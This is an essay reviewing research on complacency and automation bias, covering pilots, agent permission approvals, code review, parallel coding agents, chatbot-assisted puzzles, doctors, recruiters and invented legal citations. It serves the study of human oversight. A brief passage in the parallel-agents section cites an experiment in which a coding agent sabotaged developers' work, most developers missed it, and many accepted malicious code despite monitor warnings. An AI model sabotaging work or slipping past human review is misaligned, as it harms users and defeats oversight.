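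Attention can also drift when there is no other work to do. The University of California, Santa Barbara, describes a study in which the psychologists Casner and Schooler asked 16 airline pilots to monitor a routine simulated flight. Long stretches of watching were draining. Interruptions broke the monotony but caused lapses in attention, and the pilots' minds also wandered when nothing else was going on. Evidence from partly automated cars is mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, point out that drivers looked away from the road much more with the system on in some studies but not in others.

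If the attention account is right, tools sold as reducing workload may make people more likely to miss failures. Part of the promise is that people can do something else while the tool works, and the volunteers missed two failures in three when they had other tasks to do. This is an inference, since nobody in these experiments used a language model. The volunteers also had to do the other tasks, while an office worker can choose to stay and watch. But few people buy a time-saving tool intending to watch it work, and some already run several agents at once.

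The inference applies better to agents than to assistants. An assistant's summary arrives complete, so the user has no process to monitor, and the danger is accepting wrong output. An agent may work for an hour and take many actions that the user could monitor.

### Is complacency a real cause?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, dismissed complacency as a folk label that puts a familiar word in place of an explanation. An investigator might say that a ship's crew missed a navigation fault because they were complacent, but no observation could prove this wrong when the evidence of their complacency is that they missed the fault.

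That is a fair criticism of many accident reports. It applies less to the experiments, where "complacency" refers to a measured result and the proposed cause is where people direct their attention. The results could have ruled out that cause. For example, if people had kept missing failures when watching the gauges was their only task, competing work could not have been the explanation.

A more difficult objection, from Moray and Inagaki's *Attention and complacency* (2000), is that a missed fault does not show that someone was complacent. Nobody can watch everything, so a sensible person rarely checks things that rarely go wrong, and will sometimes miss a fault. To show complacency, a researcher has to show that people looked less often than they should have.

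A simple calculation shows how sparse good monitoring can be. Suppose each look at an agent costs *c* minutes, the agent goes wrong once every *M* minutes on average, and each minute it continues in error takes *r* minutes to put right. Someone who looks every *T* minutes notices a fault *T*/2 minutes late on average. Frequent looks waste time and rare ones let damage build up, and the total cost is lowest when

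*T* = √(2*cM* ÷ *r*)

Suppose checking on an agent takes half a minute, the agent goes wrong once in ten hours, and each minute of error takes three minutes to repair. The best interval between checks is then about 14 minutes. If the agent becomes four times as reliable, the interval doubles to 28 minutes. Someone who checks every 28 minutes notices a fault 14 minutes late on average without being complacent. The calculation assumes that damage grows gradually, so it does not apply to an agent that deletes the only copy of a file.

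Researchers have since applied this sort of test to the flight simulation. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* works out the best way for people to divide their attention between the tasks. Unlike in the calculation above, the best pattern does not depend on how reliable the automation is. Compared with the model, people in earlier data who had constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. This partly answers Moray and Inagaki, though it depends on how much weight the model gives to each look and each missed fault. In most workplaces nobody has worked out those weights, so it is usually unclear whether a person who missed something was complacent or unlucky.

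### More automation, harder falls

The more of a job a tool takes over, the less the person should have to do while it works and the more trouble they should have when it fails. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues tested this in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014) by combining the results of 18 experiments. They ranked each system by its degree of automation. The degree is higher when a system takes over later functions, such as deciding instead of gathering information, or does more within one function.

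As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell. But people coped worse when the automation failed, and they lost situation awareness, meaning they knew less about what was going on. These problems were most likely when a system went from analysing information to choosing what to do.

In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, Wickens (2021) calls this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. He illustrates it with an experiment on a simulated robotic arm of the kind astronauts use. People steered the arm by hand, steered it along a guidance line, or let an autopilot follow the line. After several hours of practice with automation that worked perfectly, they did six more trials without trouble. On the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table, and the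 hazard warning also failed.

While everything worked, the autopilot gave the fastest and most accurate results. When the coordinates were wrong, people using the autopilot did worst, with more collisions and entries into forbidden space. The guidance line alone was better than steering by hand in normal use and only slightly worse when it failed. The line therefore looks like a good compromise, at least for a job in which somebody can keep steering.

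It is less certain why people do worse. The usual explanation is loss of situation awareness, but Wickens says that its link with the degree of automation was weak in the combined data, and that a correlation would not prove it was the cause. A second experiment gives the explanation some support. In it, 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. Their performance dropped sharply the first time the aid recommended a manoeuvre into the path of another plane. It dropped much less for the half who had an extra display of the aircraft's heights, and who also knew more about the traffic.

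In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. They did not find the predicted trade-off, and they think the evidence for it is weak outside simple laboratory tasks. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from one may not carry over to the other.

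Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the plant study did not measure routine performance, which is half of the trade-off, and may have been too small to detect an effect. The plant study does not refute the effect, but it leaves open whether trained crews, who work in teams and rehearse emergencies, suffer from it as laboratory volunteers do. Most people who use an AI agent are more like the volunteers, since they work alone and have never practised handling a failure.

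An agent that prepares the office worker's whole meeting, instead of only summarising the report, has passed the point at which Onnasch and colleagues found the harm most likely. It saves her more time, but if it invites the wrong supplier, she may know too little about the arrangements to work out why.

### Approving what an agent does

Many agents ask for permission before they act, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that in practice this doesn't keep the user watching. The user has to pursue her own goal while judging each request, following the agent's plan and anticipating what could go wrong, all from dense text that arrives faster than she can read it. After enough requests, she stops paying close attention to what she approves, which is known as approval fatigue. This is a position paper, and much of its case rests on older research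 into other kinds of automation.

Claude Code, an AI coding agent, asks for permission by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests. This figure alone doesn't show whether users are complacent. It could come from users who read every request and rejected the 7% they found unwise, or from users who accepted requests without reading them and occasionally rejected one.

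Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tells more, because it compares users with different amounts of experience.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action is approved automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | about 9% |

A turn is the stretch of work from the user's instruction to the agent's next stop. The newer users had completed fewer than 50 sessions in the first row and about ten in the second. The automatic approval rate passed 40% by around 750 sessions.

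Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it would be sensible by Moray and Inagaki's standard. People had less reason to step in as the agent improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

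The data fit other explanations too. People who dislike the product seldom reach 750 sessions, so the experienced users may have been more trusting from the start. Automatic approval may also increase interruptions, because users who approve each step can stop the agent by refusing and have little need to interrupt. Interruptions are not always corrections. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. The Decoder was more sceptical about the same figures, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

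The figures don't cover the third part of complacency, the faults that users missed. Without it, nobody can tell whether interrupting 9% of turns is too little. One worrying sign comes from Anthropic's data on agents that other companies have built with its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of an agent's actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on the most complex, where an error should be harder to spot. Anthropic says this is because approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and notes that only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

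*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents mishandling files and finds that the user's review was part of the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request gave the user too little information to judge it. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they cannot show how often automatic approval does harm.

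Not all of those approvals reflect trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that people who keep clicking "allow" may do so out of habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. A user may also switch the requests off knowing the risk and thinking it worthwhile. That decision to delegate can be a bad one even when the user is paying attention.

### Checking an agent's finished work

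In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted faults in a coding agent's work, so they knew which ones people missed. They asked 36 people who could program in Python to complete six short tasks with the agent. Its code was correct in two tasks. In another two it was wrong and failed an automatic check, with a comment that explained the problem, and in the remaining two it was wrong but passed the check. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions and that passing it did not guarantee correct code.

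Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with usable results. They were nearly as confident when they failed as when they succeeded, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 faulty solutions they handed in.

This looks like a clear case of people not watching, but the record of what they did is more interesting.

| What participants did | Faulty solutions, out of 71 |
|---|---|
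| Checked in some way beyond the automatic check | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more by reading and editing the code directly. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the faulty version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, and asking the agent to "check" its code might not either. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should have been zero.

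Most participants who missed a fault had therefore checked something, but the wrong thing. Complacency in the strict sense of too little monitoring explains only part of this. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the fault and 5.8 on those where they did not, but the longer time includes the repair. Knowledge also mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Someone who uses an agent to write code she could not write herself may miss faults even when she is watching as carefully as she can.

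People may check more carefully after seeing the agent fail, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible one, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall, participants did no better on silent faults after a visible failure than on those before it. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems a fair description. It is consistent with the engine-gauge experiment, in which people stayed more alert when the automation's reliability kept changing.

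The agent in the study got four out of six tasks wrong at first, far more than a good one would on problems this short, and some participants grew suspicious and checked harder in the second half. People would probably check a more reliable agent less. But nothing depended on the code, and one participant said they would have checked more if the tasks had been serious.

### Several agents at once

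Supervising one agent leaves time to spare, and people use it to run more agents. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 researchers and developers in their organisation, which includes Microsoft Research, about running several coding agents in parallel. Participants typically ran three at a time, and they usually started another because they were waiting for the first.

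This resembles the flight simulation, except that the competing tasks are automated too. Interviewees watched for a spinning icon to stop, or glanced from window to window, and regularly found that an agent had been waiting for an answer. Errors and requests for clarification needed the quickest response but were the signals people missed most often. One interviewee sometimes missed alerts when absorbed in a single session.

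Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that plans the work, records what each agent has done and highlights any that need attention. Sixteen developers each spent 20 minutes on a set of six coding jobs with it and 20 minutes on another set without it. With the dashboard they finished an average of 5.7 jobs instead of 4.2, ran 3.3 agents at their busiest instead of 2.3, and found the agents easier to track. They did not report feeling significantly more in control or having significantly more success in redirecting an agent.

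The dashboard helped people keep up with the agents, but not necessarily judge whether the work was right. Participants did not have to review the code, so the experiment does not show whether they missed more faults while running more agents. A separate experiment that Long and colleagues cite gives some cause for concern. Among more than 100 developers working with coding agents, 94% failed to notice that the agent had sabotaged the work. Even when a monitor gave explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code.

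Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced text six to nine times as fast as an average adult reads, and three agents would triple that. No reasonable standard of monitoring can require a person to read it all, so the useful question is which parts to check. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traces how errors came to light in a team of AI agents supervised by a person. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. The person caught errors by knowing the subject, without having to read every line. But the paper counts only errors that somebody corrected, so it leaves out any that both the person and the agents overlooked.

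## Automation bias: accepting wrong output

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which someone follows a tool's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone misses something because the tool did not flag it. An office worker makes an error of commission if she tells a meeting that costs fell, repeating a mistake in an AI summary. She makes an error of omission if the summary leaves out a warning about a supplier and she never looks for one.

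Complacency is a failure to monitor a process, while automation bias is a flaw in how someone makes a decision, but the two often occur together. A person who misses a fault that the tool didn't flag has usually stopped looking for faults, and Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping problems that both depend on attention. Errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong output, are harder to attribute to poor monitoring. An office worker may read an AI summary twice, with full attention, and still accept a false claim because she doesn't check it against another source.

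*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, includes two situations under errors of commission. A person may follow automated advice without checking it against other information, or may follow it despite having seen information that contradicts it. A reminder to check might help in the first case but is unlikely to help in the second, because the person has already seen the contradictory information and believed the machine anyway.

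### The flight-simulation experiment

Much of the research on automation bias goes back to an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. They tested whether people miss more with an automatic aid than without one. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. As in the engine-gauge experiment, they steered with a joystick and watched gauges. They also pressed a button whenever the plane passed certain points on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced each event and recommended a response, and the rest had only the instruments.

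The flights contained 100 events. The aid handled 88 of them correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail and that the instruments were always right, so a student could catch every error by looking at the rest of the screen.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
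| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | None given |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students without the aid caught nearly all of the six unannounced events, so these were easy to see, and having the aid made people miss them. Of the students with the aid, only one followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. There is no comparison figure for these errors because nobody without the aid received a wrong instruction, but probably few students would have responded to a gauge that was reading normally without being told to.

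Excessive trust does not explain the result well, because students with the aid underrated it and still followed its mistakes. They thought that it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94% for both. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. They reported this feeling only after the flights, so it may have been a result of relying on the aid as well as a cause.

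The aid raised the overall score because it helped on the 88 events more than it hurt on the other 12. Students with and without the aid found the flights equally difficult and reported the same effort, and the aid did not improve their steering. These results would support a company's claim that such an aid improves performance, but not that it reduces workload.

Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports several explanations for automation bias from Skitka and her colleagues. People choose the option that takes the least thought. They also put in less effort when they share a task, much as people clap less loudly in a group than alone, and they feel less responsible for the outcome. They may also defer to a computer as they would to an authority. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and more than one could be true.

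The same article describes a simulation with pilots, who may care more about mistakes than students taking part for course credit do. During a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots before the flight of five other indicators that would confirm a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

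### What training and warnings achieve

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that automation bias affects both experts and beginners, in teams and individually, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. A second experiment in Skitka's report mostly supports this.

In that experiment, 144 students used the same simulator, either alone or in pairs. The researchers told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the instruments, and another group that they must. A third group also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

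Students who were told only that they could check followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those who had to check followed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who had learned about the errors followed 2.59. Explaining the bias therefore cut errors of commission by about a third, but these students still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions.

None of the training reduced errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six. One likely reason is that people can check a wrong instruction when it appears, but to notice an event the aid failed to announce, they have to keep checking the instruments throughout the flight.

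The "Verify" prompt had no effect on either kind of error. Like that prompt, the disclaimer that many chatbots display below every answer is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Adding a second crew member did not help either, but the co-pilots had 75 multiplication problems to work on as well as the instruments to watch. Two people both giving the screen their full attention might have done better.

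### Reasoning puzzles with an unreliable assistant

Skitka's students could find the right answer by reading a gauge. People often ask an AI assistant questions they would otherwise have to think through, so checking its answer means doing some of that thinking themselves. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied this situation in three experiments with 1,372 people in total.

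Participants answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer ten cents for the ball, but it costs five.

In the first study, 359 people took the test in a laboratory. 121 worked alone, and 238 had a chat window with GPT-4o, which they could use as much or as little as they liked. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions that made it randomly produce either the correct answer to a question or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation.

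| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available and right | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

People used the chat window on only slightly more than half of the questions, so these figures include questions on which they ignored it. When they used it, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

The 79.8% figure is the most striking result, but it overstates the harm done by the AI, because more than half of the answers were wrong even without AI, and the assistant's wrong answers were the ones people were already inclined to give. Someone who had settled on the wrong answer of ten cents before asking the assistant would still count as having followed it.

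The group that worked alone makes a better estimate possible. When the AI was wrong, having access to it lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. If the whole of that drop came from the 52.8% of cases in which people consulted it, the effect of consulting it was

14.3 ÷ 0.528 ≈ 27 points

When people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they gave its answer about 80 times out of 100. In about 27 of those 80 cases, they would have been right without it. That effect is still serious, but it is about a third of the headline figure.

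Access to the AI also made people more confident, although it was wrong about half the time. Those who worked alone rated their confidence at 65.3 out of 100 on average, and those with AI at 77.0. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the AI. Participants received no feedback, so they could discover an error only by solving the puzzle themselves.

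People who expressed more trust in AI used the assistant more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Those who did well on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow the wrong answers. The researchers could not assign these traits at random, so other differences between participants may explain part of the pattern.

The choice of puzzles probably matters too. If the assistant had given a less plausible wrong answer, such as 40 cents for the ball, it would presumably have misled fewer people. But a language model's errors are often plausible. A false claim in a summary that costs fell, for example, is easier to believe than a claim that they disappeared.

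### Time pressure

The second study tested whether people rely on AI more when they are short of time. All 485 participants could use the assistant on every question except one, which the researchers chose at random for each person. About half had 30 seconds per question, and the rest had as long as they wanted. In their analysis, Shaw and Nave separated people who used the assistant at least twice from those who used it once or never.

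| Correct answers | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The question without AI | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Used AI once or never | 51.5% | 34.0% |
| Used AI at least twice, AI right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Used AI at least twice, AI wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

Regular users whose assistant was correct did better in 30 seconds than people without AI did in unlimited time. Shaw and Nave conclude that AI can protect people from the effects of time pressure, as long as it is right. Participants chose how much to use the assistant, so the regular users may also have differed from the others in ways besides usage.

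People with a time limit consulted the assistant no more often than people without one (49.9% of questions compared with 53.9%). Once they had consulted it, they followed its wrong answers at about the same rate (72.3% compared with 74.6%).

The time limit had its clearest effect on people who rejected a wrong answer. Across the three studies, people who consulted a wrong assistant rejected its answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time. With the time limit, this fell to 6.2%, while the share who rejected its answer but still got the puzzle wrong rose to 13.8%. Some of these people may have run out of time, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer. A deadline can therefore increase errors without making people more trusting, because someone who doubts the assistant may not have time to find the right answer.

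### Pay and feedback

The third study gave 238 of its 450 participants a reason to be careful. They received 20 cents for each correct answer and a chance to win $20, and they found out immediately after each question whether they had got it right. The others received neither bonuses nor feedback.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a wrong AI answer after consulting it | 20.0% | 42.3% |
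| Followed a right AI answer after consulting it | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Correct on the question without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct with AI available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct with AI available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People rejected more than twice as many wrong answers and followed slightly more of the right ones, so they had become more selective, not just more suspicious. They still accepted most of the wrong answers. The researchers introduced the money and the feedback together, so it is unclear which helped more. Feedback may have helped a lot, because people can learn from it after a question or two that the assistant makes mistakes.

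The improvement looks smaller when compared with how people did without AI, because bonuses and feedback also made them much better at solving the puzzle by themselves. Without bonuses and feedback, people with a wrong assistant scored 11.7 points below their accuracy without AI, and with them the gap was 18.7 points. The difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance, since each person answered only one question without AI. But there is no sign that bonuses and feedback reduced the loss from a faulty assistant, even though people who got them did better in every condition.

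Participants in this study rated their confidence after each question. They were more confident when AI was available (82.2 compared with 77.5), and about equally confident whether the AI was right or wrong.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that money had a similar effect in experiments where people could decline to answer. The AI's advice was usually wrong. People with access to it almost stopped admitting they did not know, and became much more confident and less accurate. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, participants asked for advice less often, declined to answer somewhat more often, and got more answers right, but they still admitted ignorance far less than people without AI. The paper concludes that AI had changed people's willingness to use their own judgement but not their ability to do so.

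According to the same paper, people usually give other people's advice too little weight. They move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, when going halfway would make them more accurate. This resistance normally offers some protection against bad advice. Participants in these studies resisted a chatbot's advice much less, but their tasks were multiple-choice questions or puzzles with one answer, where people can't move partway towards the advice.

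### Is "cognitive surrender" a new phenomenon?

Shaw and Nave call what they observed "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. The term belongs to a broader theory that extends psychologists' common division of thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave add a System 3, the artificial reasoning that people can now call on from outside their heads. Wharton Executive Education (2026) explains their argument that the two-system framework was built for a world in which all thinking took place inside the human mind.

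They distinguish surrender from cognitive offloading, in which the person stays in charge of the problem, as an accountant using a calculator still decides what to divide. They also distinguish it from automation bias, which they regard as specific errors made with automated tools. They use "surrender" to mean a more general dependence, in which people "stop deliberative thinking altogether" and may come to believe that the AI's reasoning was their own.

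*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students using AI for mathematics, distinguishes tools that leave the reasoning to the student from tools that can do the reasoning as well. It uses this distinction to explain why generative AI reduced what students remembered, while calculators and spreadsheets did not. The tools do differ in this way, but that does not show that the students' minds worked in a new way, since a student who copied a classmate's homework in 1980 also let someone else do the reasoning.

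Shaw and Nave's own experiments give the best grounds for doubting that surrender is distinct from automation bias. Across the three studies, people who consulted the assistant when it was wrong gave its answer 73.2% of the time, and Shaw and Nave counted these responses as surrender. The same responses are errors of commission as Skitka's group defined them in the 1990s. The definition of automation bias also covers using a machine's output in place of one's own search and judgement, so it is broader than the list of errors that Shaw and Nave contrast with surrender.

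The answers also don't show how much thinking people did. A participant might spend a minute on the bat-and-ball problem, arrive at ten cents, ask the assistant, and feel reassured when it agrees. The study would record her answer as surrender, even though she had thought about the problem. Shaw and Nave also counted it as offloading when people rejected the assistant's wrong answer and solved the puzzle correctly, even though those people had done the work themselves. To show that people had stopped thinking, researchers would need evidence of how they reached their answers, for example from asking them to reason aloud.

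Shaw and Nave argue from the third study that something deeper may be happening than people using "the AI is usually right" as a rule of thumb. Feedback that the AI was often wrong should have weakened that rule, but people still accepted most of its wrong answers. However, the feedback did weaken their deference considerably, and seven questions gave them little chance to unlearn a habit formed over months of using better chatbots.

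Little criticism of the theory has been published so far. Shimabukuro (2026), in an online article written with the help of Claude, objects that Shaw and Nave give no precise reason why a tool that generates explanations should count as a new cognitive system, when philosophers have argued since the 1990s that notebooks and other aids can be part of a person's thinking. Researchers also still use the older term "automation bias" for deference to machines, as in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026).

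On present evidence, "cognitive surrender" is mostly a new name for errors of commission made with a chatbot, though the situation does seem new. The aid in the 1999 experiment gave an instruction without reasons, and the evidence against it was on the same screen. A chatbot gives reasons for its answers, on almost any subject, and often the only evidence against an answer is what users can work out for themselves. The rise in confidence may also matter, because people who feel surer of a wrong answer have less reason to recheck it.

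### Doctors and recruiters

Most participants in these experiments had no special knowledge of the task and little to lose. Professionals might be expected to know more and have more at stake. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All of them had taken a course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

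Physicians who received error-free advice scored about 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received faulty advice on three of six cases scored about 73%. If both groups did equally well on the other three cases, the gap on the cases with faulty advice was roughly twice the average gap, or more than 20 points. The physicians were free to ignore the advice, and their medical training gave them an independent way to judge it.

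This trial compared faulty AI advice with good AI advice. It had no group without AI, so it shows the harm done by faulty advice but not whether the doctors would have done better without AI. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced automation bias without eliminating it, as explaining the bias did for Skitka's students.

An older study of radiologists suggests that long experience gives some protection. In the study, described in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, researchers showed radiologists mammograms with an AI's assessment, which was deliberately wrong for some scans. On those scans, accuracy dropped from around 80% to about 22% among radiologists with little or moderate experience, and to 45% among the most experienced. The drop may overstate the harm done by the AI's errors, because the 80% appears to come from scans the AI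 assessed correctly, and radiologists working alone could have scored lower.

Errors of commission can become more common as a tool improves, because people check it less. In a 2022 working paper, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua described a field experiment that tested this with 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter assessed 44 CVs for a software engineering job. Some had no AI, and the others had an AI that was about 75%, 85% or 99% accurate. The recruiters knew which one they had.

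HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* reports that recruiters using an AI that was 75% accurate made better assessments than those using one that was 85% accurate. Recruiters with the less accurate AI spent longer on each application, checked the AI's claims, learned where it tended to go wrong, and were less likely to select its preferred candidate automatically. Those with the more accurate AI worked faster and left more of the decisions to it, which Dell'Acqua describes as "falling asleep at the wheel".

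This result goes further than Lijo's calculation, in which a better tool at first leaves the share of faulty work unchanged. The recruiters with the better AI did worse overall, so they must have reduced their own contribution by more than the tool's accuracy justified. The institute's summary does not report how much worse they did. Dell'Acqua does not advise employers to buy worse AI, and the result should not hold at every level of accuracy. Someone who accepts every recommendation from a 99% accurate tool will be right 99% of the time, which few attentive recruiters could match.

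### Invented sources in court and in a government report

The best-documented cases outside experiments come from the courts. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and accepted its wrong answer. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material in filings. By the end of 2025 it contained several hundred cases, many involving people who represented themselves.

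Such a count cannot show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI or how many false citations go unnoticed. It also over-represents errors that are easy to prove. Opposing lawyers can establish within minutes that a case does not exist, but they need much longer to show that a real case does not support the argument. Looking up each citation takes a few minutes and can prevent a fine and public embarrassment, so the effort of checking is unlikely to be the only reason lawyers file invented cases. Those who don't check have probably either not considered that a case might be invented or assumed that somebody else looked it up.

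Large firms with several layers of review have made the same mistake. In 2025 Deloitte Australia delivered a report to the Australian government, for about A$440,000, on a computer system that helps apply penalties to people on unemployment benefits. The report cited nonexistent academic works and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used GPT-4o for part of the work, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The government department said the corrections did not change the report's findings or recommendations.

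The false references could be an example of the shared responsibility that Skitka described, in which each person expects another to have checked, although Deloitte has not published an account of who reviewed what. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, exposed the false references. He became suspicious because the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field.

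## Appropriate reliance and how to measure it

People using a tool can err by following its bad advice or by rejecting its good advice, and reducing one error often increases the other. A measure of appropriate reliance therefore has to count both. The simplest measure, how often people agree with the tool, can misclassify a sensible choice as a mistake.

Reducing over-reliance on an AI tool can increase errors. Suppose a bookkeeper assigns 100 invoices to accounts. She would get 80 right alone, and an AI assistant gets 95 right. If she accepts every suggestion, she makes five errors instead of 20, but accepting those five wrong suggestions counts as over-reliance under the usual definition. If she instead overrules the assistant on ten invoices, two of which it got wrong, she corrects those two but gets the other eight wrong. She now follows only three wrong suggestions, so her over-reliance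 has fallen, but her errors have risen from five to 11.

Her eight new errors are cases of under-reliance, which is easy to overlook because it leaves little trace. If a lawyer files an invented citation, her opponents can show that it came from a chatbot, but if she ignores a chatbot's correct warning about a deadline, the court sees only that she missed the deadline. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) mentions a train accident in Baltimore that earlier researchers had linked to operators who trusted their control systems too little.

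Asking people how much they rely on a tool is a poor substitute for watching them use it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI did follow its advice more often, but their answers explained only about 18% of the variation in their behavior. In their review, Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which information about a system gave people a more accurate idea of its reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice. They also note that researchers often confuse calibrated trust with appropriate reliance.

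### Two ratios

Agreement has another flaw: a person who gives the same answer as the AI may have followed it or may have thought so all along. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate these cases by asking people for an answer, showing them the AI's advice, and then letting them change their minds. They calculate two ratios:

relative AI reliance = times the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ times the person was wrong and the AI was right

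relative self-reliance = times the person kept her own right answer ÷ times the person was right and the AI was wrong

A low first ratio indicates under-reliance, and a low second ratio indicates over-reliance. For example, suppose a claims handler decides whether each of 100 insurance claims is genuine.

| Her first answer | AI's advice | Claims | Right in the end | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
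| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Her relative AI reliance is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%, and her relative self-reliance is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%. She ends up agreeing with the AI on 88 claims, but she had already given the same answer on 70 of these, so the advice changed her mind on only 18.

She gets 76 claims right with the AI and 70 alone, so the AI has helped her. But she switched in 60% of the cases where switching was right and in 60% of the cases where it was wrong, so she would have done as well by switching at random. Switching at random produces two ratios that add up to about 100%, so neither ratio means much without the other.

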